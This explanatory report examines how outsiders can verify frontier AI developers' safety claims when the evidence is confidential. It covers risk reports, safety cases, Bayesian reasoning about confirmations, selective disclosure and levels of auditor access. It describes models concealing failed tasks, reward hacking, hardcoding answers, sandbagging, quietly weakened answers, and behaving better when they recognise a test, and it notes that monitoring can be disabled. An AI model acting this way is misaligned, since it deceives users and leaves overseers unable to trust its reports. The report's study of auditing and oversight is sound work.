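# Verifying AI developers' safety-progress claims when the evidence is confidential

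## What do developers claim about safety progress, and why can outsiders not check it?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, regularly tell the public that their systems have become safer. They announce that a model resists some form of misuse, that a monitoring system is running, or that they have met a research goal. This report calls such statements *safety-progress claims*. A *milestone* is a stated safety result with a test for whether the developer has met it, and usually a deadline. Governments, customers and insurers have to decide how far to rely on safety-progress claims, but much of the evidence is confidential, often for good reason. Most readers therefore depend on the word of the developer or of a *verifier*, which is any party outside the company that checks the claim, such as a reviewer, evaluator, auditor or government body.

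For example, in 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote a pilot *risk report*, a document that argues from evidence how much risk a developer's models pose. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, read the full text and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's confidence came partly from Anthropic's estimate of how far it had scaled up "effective compute" in training Opus 4. Readers of the public version could not see this estimate. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with some fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic's argument relied on Opus 4 being too unreliable at long, complex tasks to carry out serious sabotage, and a very large increase in effective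 compute would have made that harder to believe.

METR said the only redacted content *material* to its assessment, meaning able to change a reader's conclusion, was this estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. It thought Anthropic was right to redact the estimate. METR had seen the figure but said in an appendix that it had not been able to verify it directly.

### Four kinds of claim

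Anthropic makes most of its safety-progress claims in two series of documents. The *Risk Report* of February 2026 compares what Anthropic's models can do with the protections around them. It was the first published under version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risk. The *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and records what happened to each.

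OpenAI has turned to safety cases, a practice that comes from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and do not cover deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). The fullest press account is *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, on a Chinese financial news site. It reports that a second staff member writes a dissent report that looks for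 flaws in the case, and that each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. Auditors are to have enough access to check whether the argument holds.

The claims inside these documents are of four kinds, and each can mislead in its own way.

Anthropic has reported a *measured result* for its work on jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding them. On 19 October it declared the goal met, ahead of a January 2027 target. Its automated system was compared with the best human submission on eight bounty questions and three generations of classifiers (filters that guard against dangerous use), and it won 23 of the 24 pairings and tied the other. This is unusually specific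 for a company announcement. However, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the test for the milestone was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty findings. Anthropic made that judgement itself, and a fuller write-up is still to come. The goal had also covered chemical weapons, but the reported comparison used only biological weapons classifiers. Without the questions or the scoring rule, outsiders cannot tell how much either point matters.

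A claim that a *safeguard is in place* needs different evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted in November, states that the company now monitors its frontier models across most deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. To check this, an outsider would need to know which deployments are monitored, what counts as a tool, and how often the monitor catches the behaviour it is meant to catch. A developer could make a confident claim about monitoring whether it had full coverage by a weak monitor or half coverage by a good one. According to a security blogger at ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its own monitoring misses some agentic use, in which a model acts through tools with little supervision, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring.

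*Absence* claims take the form "we looked for X and found no sign of it". Anthropic checked a representative sample of its later-stage training data and rewards for conflicts with Claude's Constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. In October it reported that a recent re-run "again flagged nothing". How reassuring that is depends on how many items the check covered and how reliably it detects bad ones. Suppose a share *p* of the items is bad, the check catches a bad item with probability *r*, and it covers *n* items drawn at random. The chance of a clean result is then (1 − *pr*)ⁿ. If one item in a thousand is bad and the check catches half of the bad items it covers, a sample of a thousand would still come back clean about 61% of the time. Anthropic's log entry doesn't include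 the sample size or the detection rate. A year earlier, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and to share them with reviewers, if it wanted its statements about finding no concerning incidents to be convincing.

Developers also make *forecasts*. Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. It expects to have accomplished most of its Roadmap goals by then. Outsiders can check the reasoning behind a forecast when it appears, but they have to wait to check the outcome. The Roadmap's record so far is mixed. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in the jailbreak goal but reached it early. It moved one phase of a security project from May to September. It retired its main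 alignment goal in October, shortly after the target date, and conceded that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that these are "public goals" rather than commitments, and that under the wider policy Anthropic promises a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. That seems fair, though a public log of changed dates does give outsiders evidence they can use to criticize the company.

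### Why the evidence stays secret

Anthropic (2025) said in the pilot report that it redacted text from the public version if the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify the disclosure. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, repeats both grounds almost word for word. Developers can also cite legal privilege, their customers' data and the security of their own systems. These are good reasons for withholding some kinds of evidence but weak reasons for withholding others.

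The argument for trade secrecy is strongest for details that would help a rival build a model, such as the scale-up in compute, the filtering of training data, and the training methods. METR accepted that disclosing such details would plausibly benefit Anthropic's competitors. The argument is much weaker for the results of safety tests, because a rival would learn very little about how to build a model from knowing how often one misreported its work.

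The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold working jailbreaks or the exact holes in a monitor, but a weak reason to withhold the fact that a weakness exists or how long it stayed open. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its monitoring weaknesses out of the public August report so that they would not enter search indexes or training data. The mention of training data suggests that the company is worried about future models as well as human readers. Redaction can also go further than necessary. In August Anthropic published a critique of its own report, generated with a Claude model. The critique objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment when it could have published an abstracted version, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic called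 the criticisms fair.

Security in the narrow sense means the company's own defences, especially those around the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the company has a strong reason to keep its network layouts and access controls secret. It usually has no such reason to withhold a general description of the controls, and Anthropic published one in its February report. The entry just before that description in the table of contents reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers cannot tell even what subject the missing appendix covers.

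Protecting customer data is a good reason to withhold transcripts, which may contain a client's code or a patient's history, but a poor reason to withhold counts. Some of the evidence may also not exist. Anthropic offers many customers "zero data retention", and acknowledges that offering it to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse. If a developer claims that something did not happen in traffic nobody stored, no later reviewer can check the claim, however much access the developer grants.

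Legal privilege protects communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, such as a lawyer's opinion on whether an incident broke the law. The company can lose this protection by showing the communications to a third party. In American law, privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so logs and test scores do not become privileged when a lawyer reads them. But if lawyers run the whole investigation of an incident, much of the analysis becomes hard to share.

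No developer gives embarrassment as a reason for redaction, but outsiders cannot tell whether a redacted passage is dangerous or merely embarrassing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. It also notes that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. In response, it points out that companies in many industries already show secrets to financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers (specialists hired to break into a client's systems) under controlled terms. Most of the reasons above are arguments against publishing the material, and they are much weaker against showing it to a few people bound to keep it confidential.

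### The two gaps

When a developer's safety evidence is confidential, the public has to rely on a verifier to check it. The public may remain unpersuaded because the verifier sees too little of the evidence or cannot test it, or because the verifier is persuaded but cannot share the evidence that persuaded it.

METR's review had both problems. METR had Anthropic's effective-compute estimate and some of the method behind it, but no direct way to confirm the figure. Even if Anthropic had handed over its training records and METR had recomputed the figure exactly, readers of the public report would still have had to take METR's word for it. METR's word may well be more reliable than Anthropic's, but readers must then judge METR's competence and independence, what it did, and what it was free to write. The same holds for the "assurance checklist" that METR asked Anthropic to complete, a set of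 assumptions about the model on which METR's assessment rested. METR published the questions and confirmed that Anthropic had answered them, but it could not publish the answers.

Developers can also publish figures that outsiders cannot verify. OpenAI has released figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. It proposes to use perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set limits on how capable AI systems may become. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, the figures come from the company's internal code and third parties cannot verify them.

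Some claims have no outside verifier. Anthropic shares the unredacted Roadmap with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company created to help choose the board. Some external reviewers do see the text that Anthropic redacts from its risk reports.

### A milestone to work with

The methods for closing these gaps are easier to compare when applied to a single claim. A hypothetical developer announces this milestone: *by 30 June, the model conceals a failed task in fewer than 1% of runs on a held-out test, down from 4%.* "Held-out" means the developer kept the test tasks out of the model's training. The claim is a forecast until 30 June and a measured result after that.

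The behaviour is real. When OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the interview.

To believe the hypothetical claim, an outsider would need to know at least the following.

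- Which model did the developer test? It may have been the version that customers use, an internal one, or a snapshot from the middle of training, with or without extra safeguards around it.
- Which test was it, and was it the same test in both measurements? An easier second test lowers the rate by itself. The outsider would also want evidence that the tasks really were held out. According to the critique that Anthropic published in August, a mechanism for excluding data from training had failed repeatedly and some evaluations had leaked in. And a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.
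- Which runs count? If the 1% is a share of all runs, it can fall without any gain in honesty. A model that fails 40% of its tasks and conceals a tenth of those failures scores 4%. Improve its skills until it fails only 9%, still concealing a tenth, and it scores 0.9%.
- Who graded the runs, and how well? If the grader is another AI model that misses half of all concealments, a measured 0.9% stands for a true rate of 1.8%.
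- What did the developer leave out? Suppose the true rate is 2% and the test has 100 independent runs, so that passing means no concealments at all. The model passes about 13% of the time. Let the developer repeat the whole test ten times and report only the best attempt, and the chance of a pass to announce rises to about 76%.

Developers have no strong reason to keep most of this secret. Publishing the number of runs, the denominator, the grader's error rate and the number of earlier attempts would hardly help a competitor or an attacker. Developers do have a strong reason to withhold the test tasks, because a later model may train on them once they are public, and the test would then no longer be held out.

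## How much should a confirmation change an outsider's mind?

Suppose 30 June has passed and the hypothetical developer announces that it met its milestone, with the model now concealing a failed task in fewer than 1% of runs. An outsider had put the chance of meeting the milestone at 60%. How far the outsider should raise that figure depends on how likely the developer was to make the same announcement if the model had fallen short.

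Bayes' rule gives the amount. It is easiest to use with odds, so 60% becomes 60 to 40, or 1.5. The rule is then:

*odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)*

Statisticians call the part in brackets the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence is equally likely either way and belief doesn't change. Milgrom (1981) calls such a signal "neutral" in *Good News and Bad News*, a paper on how people in markets interpret information.

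Suppose the developer always announces success when it has met the milestone, and announces it 80% of the time when it hasn't. Those false announcements need not all be lies, since the developer may have used an easier test or counted runs generously. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, so an announcement raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.875, and the outsider's belief from 60% to about 65%.

A better reviewer might confirm 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A confirmation is then 4.75 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and it raises an outsider's belief in the claim from the same 60% to about 88%. If this reviewer publicly declines to confirm, that belief falls to about 9%.

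The value of a confirmation depends almost entirely on how often the reviewer confirms false claims, here 20% of the time. If the reviewer never turned down a true claim, an outsider's belief after a confirmation would rise only half a point above 88%. If the reviewer confirmed just 5% of false claims, it would rise to nearly 97%. Pressure on the reviewer raises the rate of false confirmations. Suppose the reviewer depends on the developer for its next contract, as many auditors do on their clients, and so confirms 60% of false claims. A confirmation then moves belief from 60% to about 70%, not much further than the developer's own announcement did. The report might read the same whether or not the reviewer was under this pressure.

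These rates are illustrative. Outsiders will rarely know the real ones, because a false claim that gets past a reviewer tends to stay undiscovered. But they can sometimes work out how much a check could show at best. Suppose an incorruptible reviewer reruns the held-out test 100 times and confirms the claim only if the model conceals nothing. A model with a true concealment rate of 2% would still pass 13% of the time, while one at 0.9%, which has met the milestone, would pass only about 40% of the time. A pass is about three times as likely from the second model, so it raises an outsider's belief in the claim to 82%. With 1,000 runs and at most nine concealments allowed, the two models would pass about 0.5% and 59% of the time, and a pass would raise that belief above 99%. An outsider would learn more from the number of runs than from how confident the reviewer sounds.

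People also start from different beliefs. When the first reviewer confirms, a sceptic who began at 20% should move to 54%, and an admirer who began at 90% should move to 98%. They still disagree, even though both have updated correctly. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows roughly that each person expects a more informative test to move the other's belief closer, on average, to where he himself started. Here the admirer expects the review to raise the sceptic from 20% to about 48%, and the sceptic expects it to lower the admirer from 90% to about 58%. Both therefore have a reason to ask for a better check. A developer that believes its own claim does too, unless the check is costly.

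### Selective publication

The 88% figure holds only if the outsider would have seen the review whatever it concluded. Suppose instead that the developer can commission three independent reviewers and publish one favourable report. If the claim is true, at least one reviewer will almost certainly confirm it. If it is false, the chance that all three refuse is 0.8³, or 51%, so the developer has a favourable report to publish 49% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops to about 2, and the outsider's belief should reach only about 75%. With ten reviewers it should reach only 63%, which makes the report almost worthless as evidence, even if the reviewer was careful and honest.

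An outsider who saw all the reports could judge the claim much more accurately. Three confirmations out of three would justify more than 99% confidence in it, and one out of three would justify about 3%, even though the one published report could be identical in both cases.

These figures depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If all three accept the developer's faulty grader, three confirmations deserve little more weight than one, although the developer also gains less by trying several reviewers to find one who will confirm its claim. Selective disclosure can also make other evidence misleading, as when a developer seals ten forecasts and opens only the ones that came true.

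A developer can rule this out by naming the reviewer, the question and the publication date before anyone knows the result. The developer could still withhold an unfavourable report, but outsiders would know to ask for it.

### What silence means

According to a well-known argument in economics, withholding the report shouldn't work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller whose box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. Buyers always assume the lowest number that fits his statement, so the seller does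 best to disclose the true number.

Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. When the buyer can take in only a few pieces, Milgrom finds that the salesman shows the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This explains the gap between 75% and 3% in the example of the three reviewers. If outsiders will only ever read one report, a single favourable report justifies 75%. If they know that the developer has three reports and could easily have published them all, they should assume that the two it withheld were unfavourable, which justifies 3%.

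The argument relies on assumptions that often fail for AI developers. If it always held, confidentiality would matter much less, because outsiders would treat every withheld test result as a failure and developers would publish any result better than a failure.

One is that buyers can verify what the seller does disclose. Grossman contrasts a statement that a box holds ten oranges, which anyone can check afterwards at no cost, with a statement that the product will "make the buyer happy". A concealment rate is closer to the first statement because it can be checked by counting, but the public can't count the runs, so a verifier has to do it for them. Where direct proof is too costly, Grossman proposes a warranty on something that people can observe later. His example is a lawyer who charges $1,000 for a lost case and $10,000 for a won one. The developer could similarly promise to compensate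 customers if a later outside test puts the concealment rate above 1%. A warranty on failures that customers notice wouldn't help, because customers miss the concealed ones.

Another assumption is that disclosure is free. Suppose the box is equally likely to hold any number of apples up to 100, buyers pay a dollar an apple, and proving the count costs the seller $10. A seller with fewer than about 20 apples does better by keeping quiet, and buyers will pay about $10 for an unlabelled box. If proof costs $30, sellers keep quiet up to about 60 apples. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001) recounts Verrecchia's 1983 result that the threshold for disclosure rises with a fixed cost. Verrecchia later found that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more. Outsiders should therefore judge a developer more harshly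 for withholding the result of a large, careful test than for withholding a noisy pilot.

Outsiders can also judge a redaction by how much publishing the information would hurt the developer. They can conclude little when a developer withholds its training compute, but if it leaves out something as harmless to publish as the number of runs, they have good reason to assume the worst. They shouldn't accept the word "proprietary" as an explanation by itself. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, uses the word for any information whose disclosure could alter a firm's future earnings. A bad safety result fits that definition if publishing it would drive customers away.

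The most important assumption here is that outsiders know the evidence exists. Milgrom concedes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves aside the case in which nobody can check how many pieces of data the salesman has. The line of research that followed Dye's paper centers on that case. In these models, as *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency* (2021) describes them, a manager with no information has to stay silent, and a manager with bad information also stays silent and passes for one with no information.

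Suppose the developer would publish a review only if it was favourable, and has published none. If outsiders know that a review took place, their belief should fall from 60% to about 9%, just as it would after a public refusal to confirm. If they think there was an even chance of a review, it should fall only to 47%, and if they think the chance was one in ten, to 58%. A developer that withholds an unfavourable review therefore loses little credibility when outside reviews are rare and unannounced, because outsiders can't tell it from the many developers that never commissioned one.

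Inconclusive tests also make it easier to hide bad results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes fail to settle the quality of a product. When the seller knows the quality is low, he keeps quiet, and buyers think slightly better of the product than it deserves because the tests might have been inconclusive. AI developers can call a result inconclusive on the grounds that the model recognized it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. This will often be a good reason, but outsiders will find it hard to tell when it isn't.

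The freedom to hide failures can also affect which projects a developer chooses. In *Disclosure and Choice*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) give the example of an agent who picks between a project worth 4 for certain and a gamble worth 6 or 0 with equal chances. The agent wants an observer to think well of the outcome, and will sometimes be able to prove what it was. If the observer expects the safe project, the agent gains by secretly taking the gamble, because he can show a 6 and hide a 0. When he can get proof no more than half the time, he ends up taking the gamble, which is worth 3 on average, and the observer anticipates this and values the project accordingly. For the same reason, a developer could prefer a spectacular but unreliable safeguard to a dull one that works. In their model, the distortion disappears when an opponent, who wants the observer to think less of the project,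 is as likely as the agent to hold the evidence. This supports giving critics access, though in practice a developer will nearly always know more than they do.

### When a false claim pays

The examples so far have treated the developer's rate of false announcements as a fixed 80%. In reality the rate depends partly on what the developer expects to happen if it makes a false claim. In a simple inspection model, the developer gains *G* from a false claim and loses *L* if a verifier exposes it. The verifier checks the claim with probability *c*, and a check detects the falsehood with probability *d*. The false claim pays if

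*G > c × d × L*

Suppose a developer gains 10 from a false claim and loses 100 if caught, and a check detects a false claim half the time. If verifiers check a fraction *c* of claims, the expected loss from a false claim is 50*c*, so they must check more than 20% of claims to make a false one unprofitable.

This kind of deterrence would make even unchecked claims more informative. If the threat of a check cut the developer's rate of false announcements from 80% to 20%, its announcement alone would raise an outsider's confidence from 60% to 88%, as much as the reviewer's confirmation did.

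The loss is probably the hardest quantity to estimate. Much of it would have to be lost future business. In Klein and Leffler's 1981 model, as Rasmusen (1989) summarises it in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, sellers keep quality high because they expect to earn more than their costs on later sales. An AI developer would lose less if its customers mainly want the most capable model, or if the verifier can't publish what it finds. The gain may also be far larger than 10 when a claim clears the way for a major release. At a gain of 60, even checking every claim would not be enough, because the expected loss can't exceed 50.

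The model also assumes that the developer can't predict the checks. If it knows which fifth of its claims a verifier will examine, it can be careless about the rest. Checks that work are also hard to keep funding, because once developers stop making false claims, every check confirms the claim, and whoever pays for the checks may decide they are a waste of money.

The model describes a developer that knows its claim is false, so honest error needs separate treatment. A developer that is unsure, and thinks its claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, will announce if *G* exceeds *p × c × d × L*. When verifiers check 20% of claims, it has reason to announce unless it is certain that the claim is false. When they check every claim, it announces only if it is at least 80% sure. Extra checks therefore encourage care as well as honesty. Heavier penalties can do the same, but they also fall on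 developers whose true claims are wrongly rejected. If a reviewer checks every claim and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, announcing even a true result becomes unprofitable once the loss exceeds 200.

Penalties do little about errors that the developer doesn't suspect. Suppose it runs the 100-run test once on each of 20 versions of its model, all with a true rate of 2%. There is a 94% chance that at least one passes, and the developer may sincerely believe that this version is better than the others. Milgrom describes the same problem in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be one who overestimated what the prize was worth. Repeating the test on fresh runs would usually catch the mistake, since the chosen version would fail 87% of the time.

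The chance of detecting a false claim varies widely between claims. It is zero for a claim about customer traffic that the developer never stored, so neither more checks nor a heavier penalty would deter anyone from making one. For the concealment milestone, the chance depends on whether the verifier can run the model or only read the developer's table of results.

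## How much access does a check need?

A verifier who can only read the developer's table of results can catch little beyond arithmetic errors. One who can query the model can run new tests, and one who can open the experiment logs can count the attempts left out of the table. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of these differences, with some of the terms borrowed from software testing. With *black-box* access, an auditor sends inputs to a system and sees only the outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access lets the auditor inspect everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), and fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples).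 *Outside-the-box* access covers the material around the model, such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argue that a limited number of queries can reveal a failure but can't, without further assumptions, rule out all failures. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, and ordinary test sets tend to miss rare triggers. This is a strong objection to black-box checks of worst-case claims, such as "no jailbreak gets through". It is a weaker objection to checks of the hypothetical concealment milestone, which concerns an average that a large enough random sample can estimate.

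*Black-box* access is also a minimum, and verifiers with deeper access still need it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that queries give concrete evidence about the specific system being audited, are easy for auditors to repeat, and work whatever is inside the system. A verifier who studied only the weights and documents might never see how the product behaves.

### Which claims each level can test

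Anyone with an account can test claims about the product as sold. An outsider could give the model a thousand tasks, some of them impossible, and count how often it hides a failure. A high count would cast doubt on the milestone, though the developer could reply that its own held-out test was different. Outsiders can refute a claim of jailbreak resistance more conclusively, by finding a jailbreak. But they can't tell which part of the product produced an answer, because a public interface doesn't separate the model from the filters around it.

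To check a claim that a model is unable to do something, a tester needs a version with the safeguards off. If a filtered model gives no help with a dangerous pathogen, the tester doesn't know whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards blocked the answer. The developer can switch off the filters for the tester, or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes both as black-box access, since the tester still sees only outputs. "Black-box" access can therefore range from an ordinary subscription to considerable help from the developer. A verifier learns nothing about a filter from tests with the filter off, so a claim that a safeguard works needs a separate test with the safeguard on.

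A model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. For the concealment milestone, this may be the most useful thing a developer could share. When a model reports success on a task that failed, its reasoning can show whether it noticed the failure and concealed it or simply made a mistake. Without the reasoning, the grader has to guess. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, looked for signs that four models would sabotage safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. It found no sabotage by any of the four, but that is weaker evidence about GPT-5 than about the others.

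Access to weights and activations matters most for checking claims that a model lacks a behavior or ability. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. A black-box tester can compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users, but may not ask the questions that would reveal a difference. A tester with access to activations can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If no classifier can do this, the model is very unlikely to be tailoring its answers to those politics. Fine-tuning helps test whether an ability is really absent, because training on a few examples can bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

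The tests can run on the developer's servers, or the verifier can work on the premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, so the verifier doesn't need a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues think developers' own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to competitors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees. Yet Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited" and that outside access in general depended on the developer's discretion.

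Even full access to the model doesn't show how many times the developer ran the test, including discarded attempts, which deployments a monitor covers, or how often the monitor was switched off. To check those claims, the verifier needs training data, experiment logs and monitoring records. Much of the doubt about the concealment milestone concerns facts like these. A verifier with the logs, the graded transcripts and the ability to rerun the test could settle most of that doubt without access to the weights, which developers have the strongest reason to guard.

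A verifier with access to internal documents and staff can learn things that nobody thought to log, such as why the developer changed the test in May and who objected. A verifier who receives documents only on request has to know what to ask for, and talking to staff helps with that. At the other extreme, the developer shows nothing and provides an *attestation*, a signed statement that a specified fact is true. Charnock and colleagues mention one in which OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. An attestation makes lying riskier for the company, but a verifier who relies on one hasn't checked the fact.

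Charnock and colleagues treat time as a form of access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. With three weeks or less, outside evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, and they often get much less time than that. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's Astra model and narrowed its assessment to fit, but was given only four.

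### Can auditors find a hidden behaviour?

Casper and colleagues' argument implies that auditors with deeper access should find more. Researchers can test this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such an "auditing game" in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises and builds on that study. The planted objective was reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated without knowing what it was, and three found it. The study also introduced a technique that later auditors have adopted, in which the model writes the *user's* next message. A model trained to conceal something when it answers as the assistant may reveal it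 when it writes as the user.

The result shows that such an audit can succeed, but not how often. Even if the four teams were a random sample of competent auditors, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of a team's access from the effect of its skill. And because all four examined the same model, the result is weak evidence about models with other objectives or training. Real auditors also can't assume there is something to find, as players of an auditing game can.

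Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test, using an AI agent instead of human teams. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

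White-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools. On the models easiest to audit, white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

This is evidence that deeper access doesn't always produce a better audit, but it doesn't refute Casper and colleagues. The agent caused some of the failures. One target had learned to cheat on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected answers. A white-box tool picked out internal features related to competitive programming, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have done better. The best black-box tools also relied on controls that ordinary chat products don't usually offer, such as making the model begin its answer with words the auditor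 has chosen. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

The 56 models are an imperfect guide. Their main versions all come from one open model, and behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training. Most of the study's authors worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, but they released the models so that others can repeat the work.

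Across all tools, the agent found the behaviour in the hardest models only 22% of the time. If verifiers detected false safety claims at that rate, they would have to check more than 45% of claims in the earlier inspection example, rather than 20%, to make a false claim unprofitable.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A verifier can run a test correctly but on the wrong model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), a paragraph in the card revealed that Fable would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but users couldn't tell when it affected an answer, so an evaluator who got a poor answer to such a request couldn't have known whether the model had failed or the policy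 had weakened the answer. Researchers and developers began objecting within hours of the release. Anthropic soon apologised and said it would make the safeguards behind this policy visible, according to a Wired report that Willison (2026) quotes.

The visible safeguards also made Fable 5 hard to measure. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, filters screened every prompt for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. When a prompt was blocked, testers who used the programming interface got a refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic's coding app recorded the switch only in a separate log. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a wrong answer. Neither score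 measures Fable's own ability, because the first includes another model's answers and the second marks Fable wrong on questions it might have answered correctly. A test with the filters off would measure that ability, but the public can't use Fable without the filters.

A confirmation of the concealment milestone applies to the product only if the tested version matches it in weights, safeguards, settings (including standing instructions and tools), and date. Developers change all of these often. Charnock and colleagues note that longer testing can make the problem worse, because the model may change substantially between the start of a 20-day evaluation and the release. A verifier should therefore name the exact version it tested and say which safeguards were on.

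A dishonest developer could go further and serve a better-behaved version to accounts that it knows belong to testers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that if companies secretly altered their models' answers when people used them, others would find it very hard to know. A verifier can partly protect itself by buying an ordinary account under another name and repeating the test there. If one version conceals 0.9% of the time and the other 2%, the verifier would need about 1,850 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The repeated test would also fail if the developer's system recognised the test tasks themselves. Cryptographic methods might one day prove which model produced an answer, but a verifier can use undercover testing now.

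### What full access does not cure

Even a verifier with the right model, the weights, the logs and enough time could confirm a false claim if the model recognises tests (evaluation awareness) and behaves better during them.

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's). Because the models were asked to make this judgement, the scores don't show that a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

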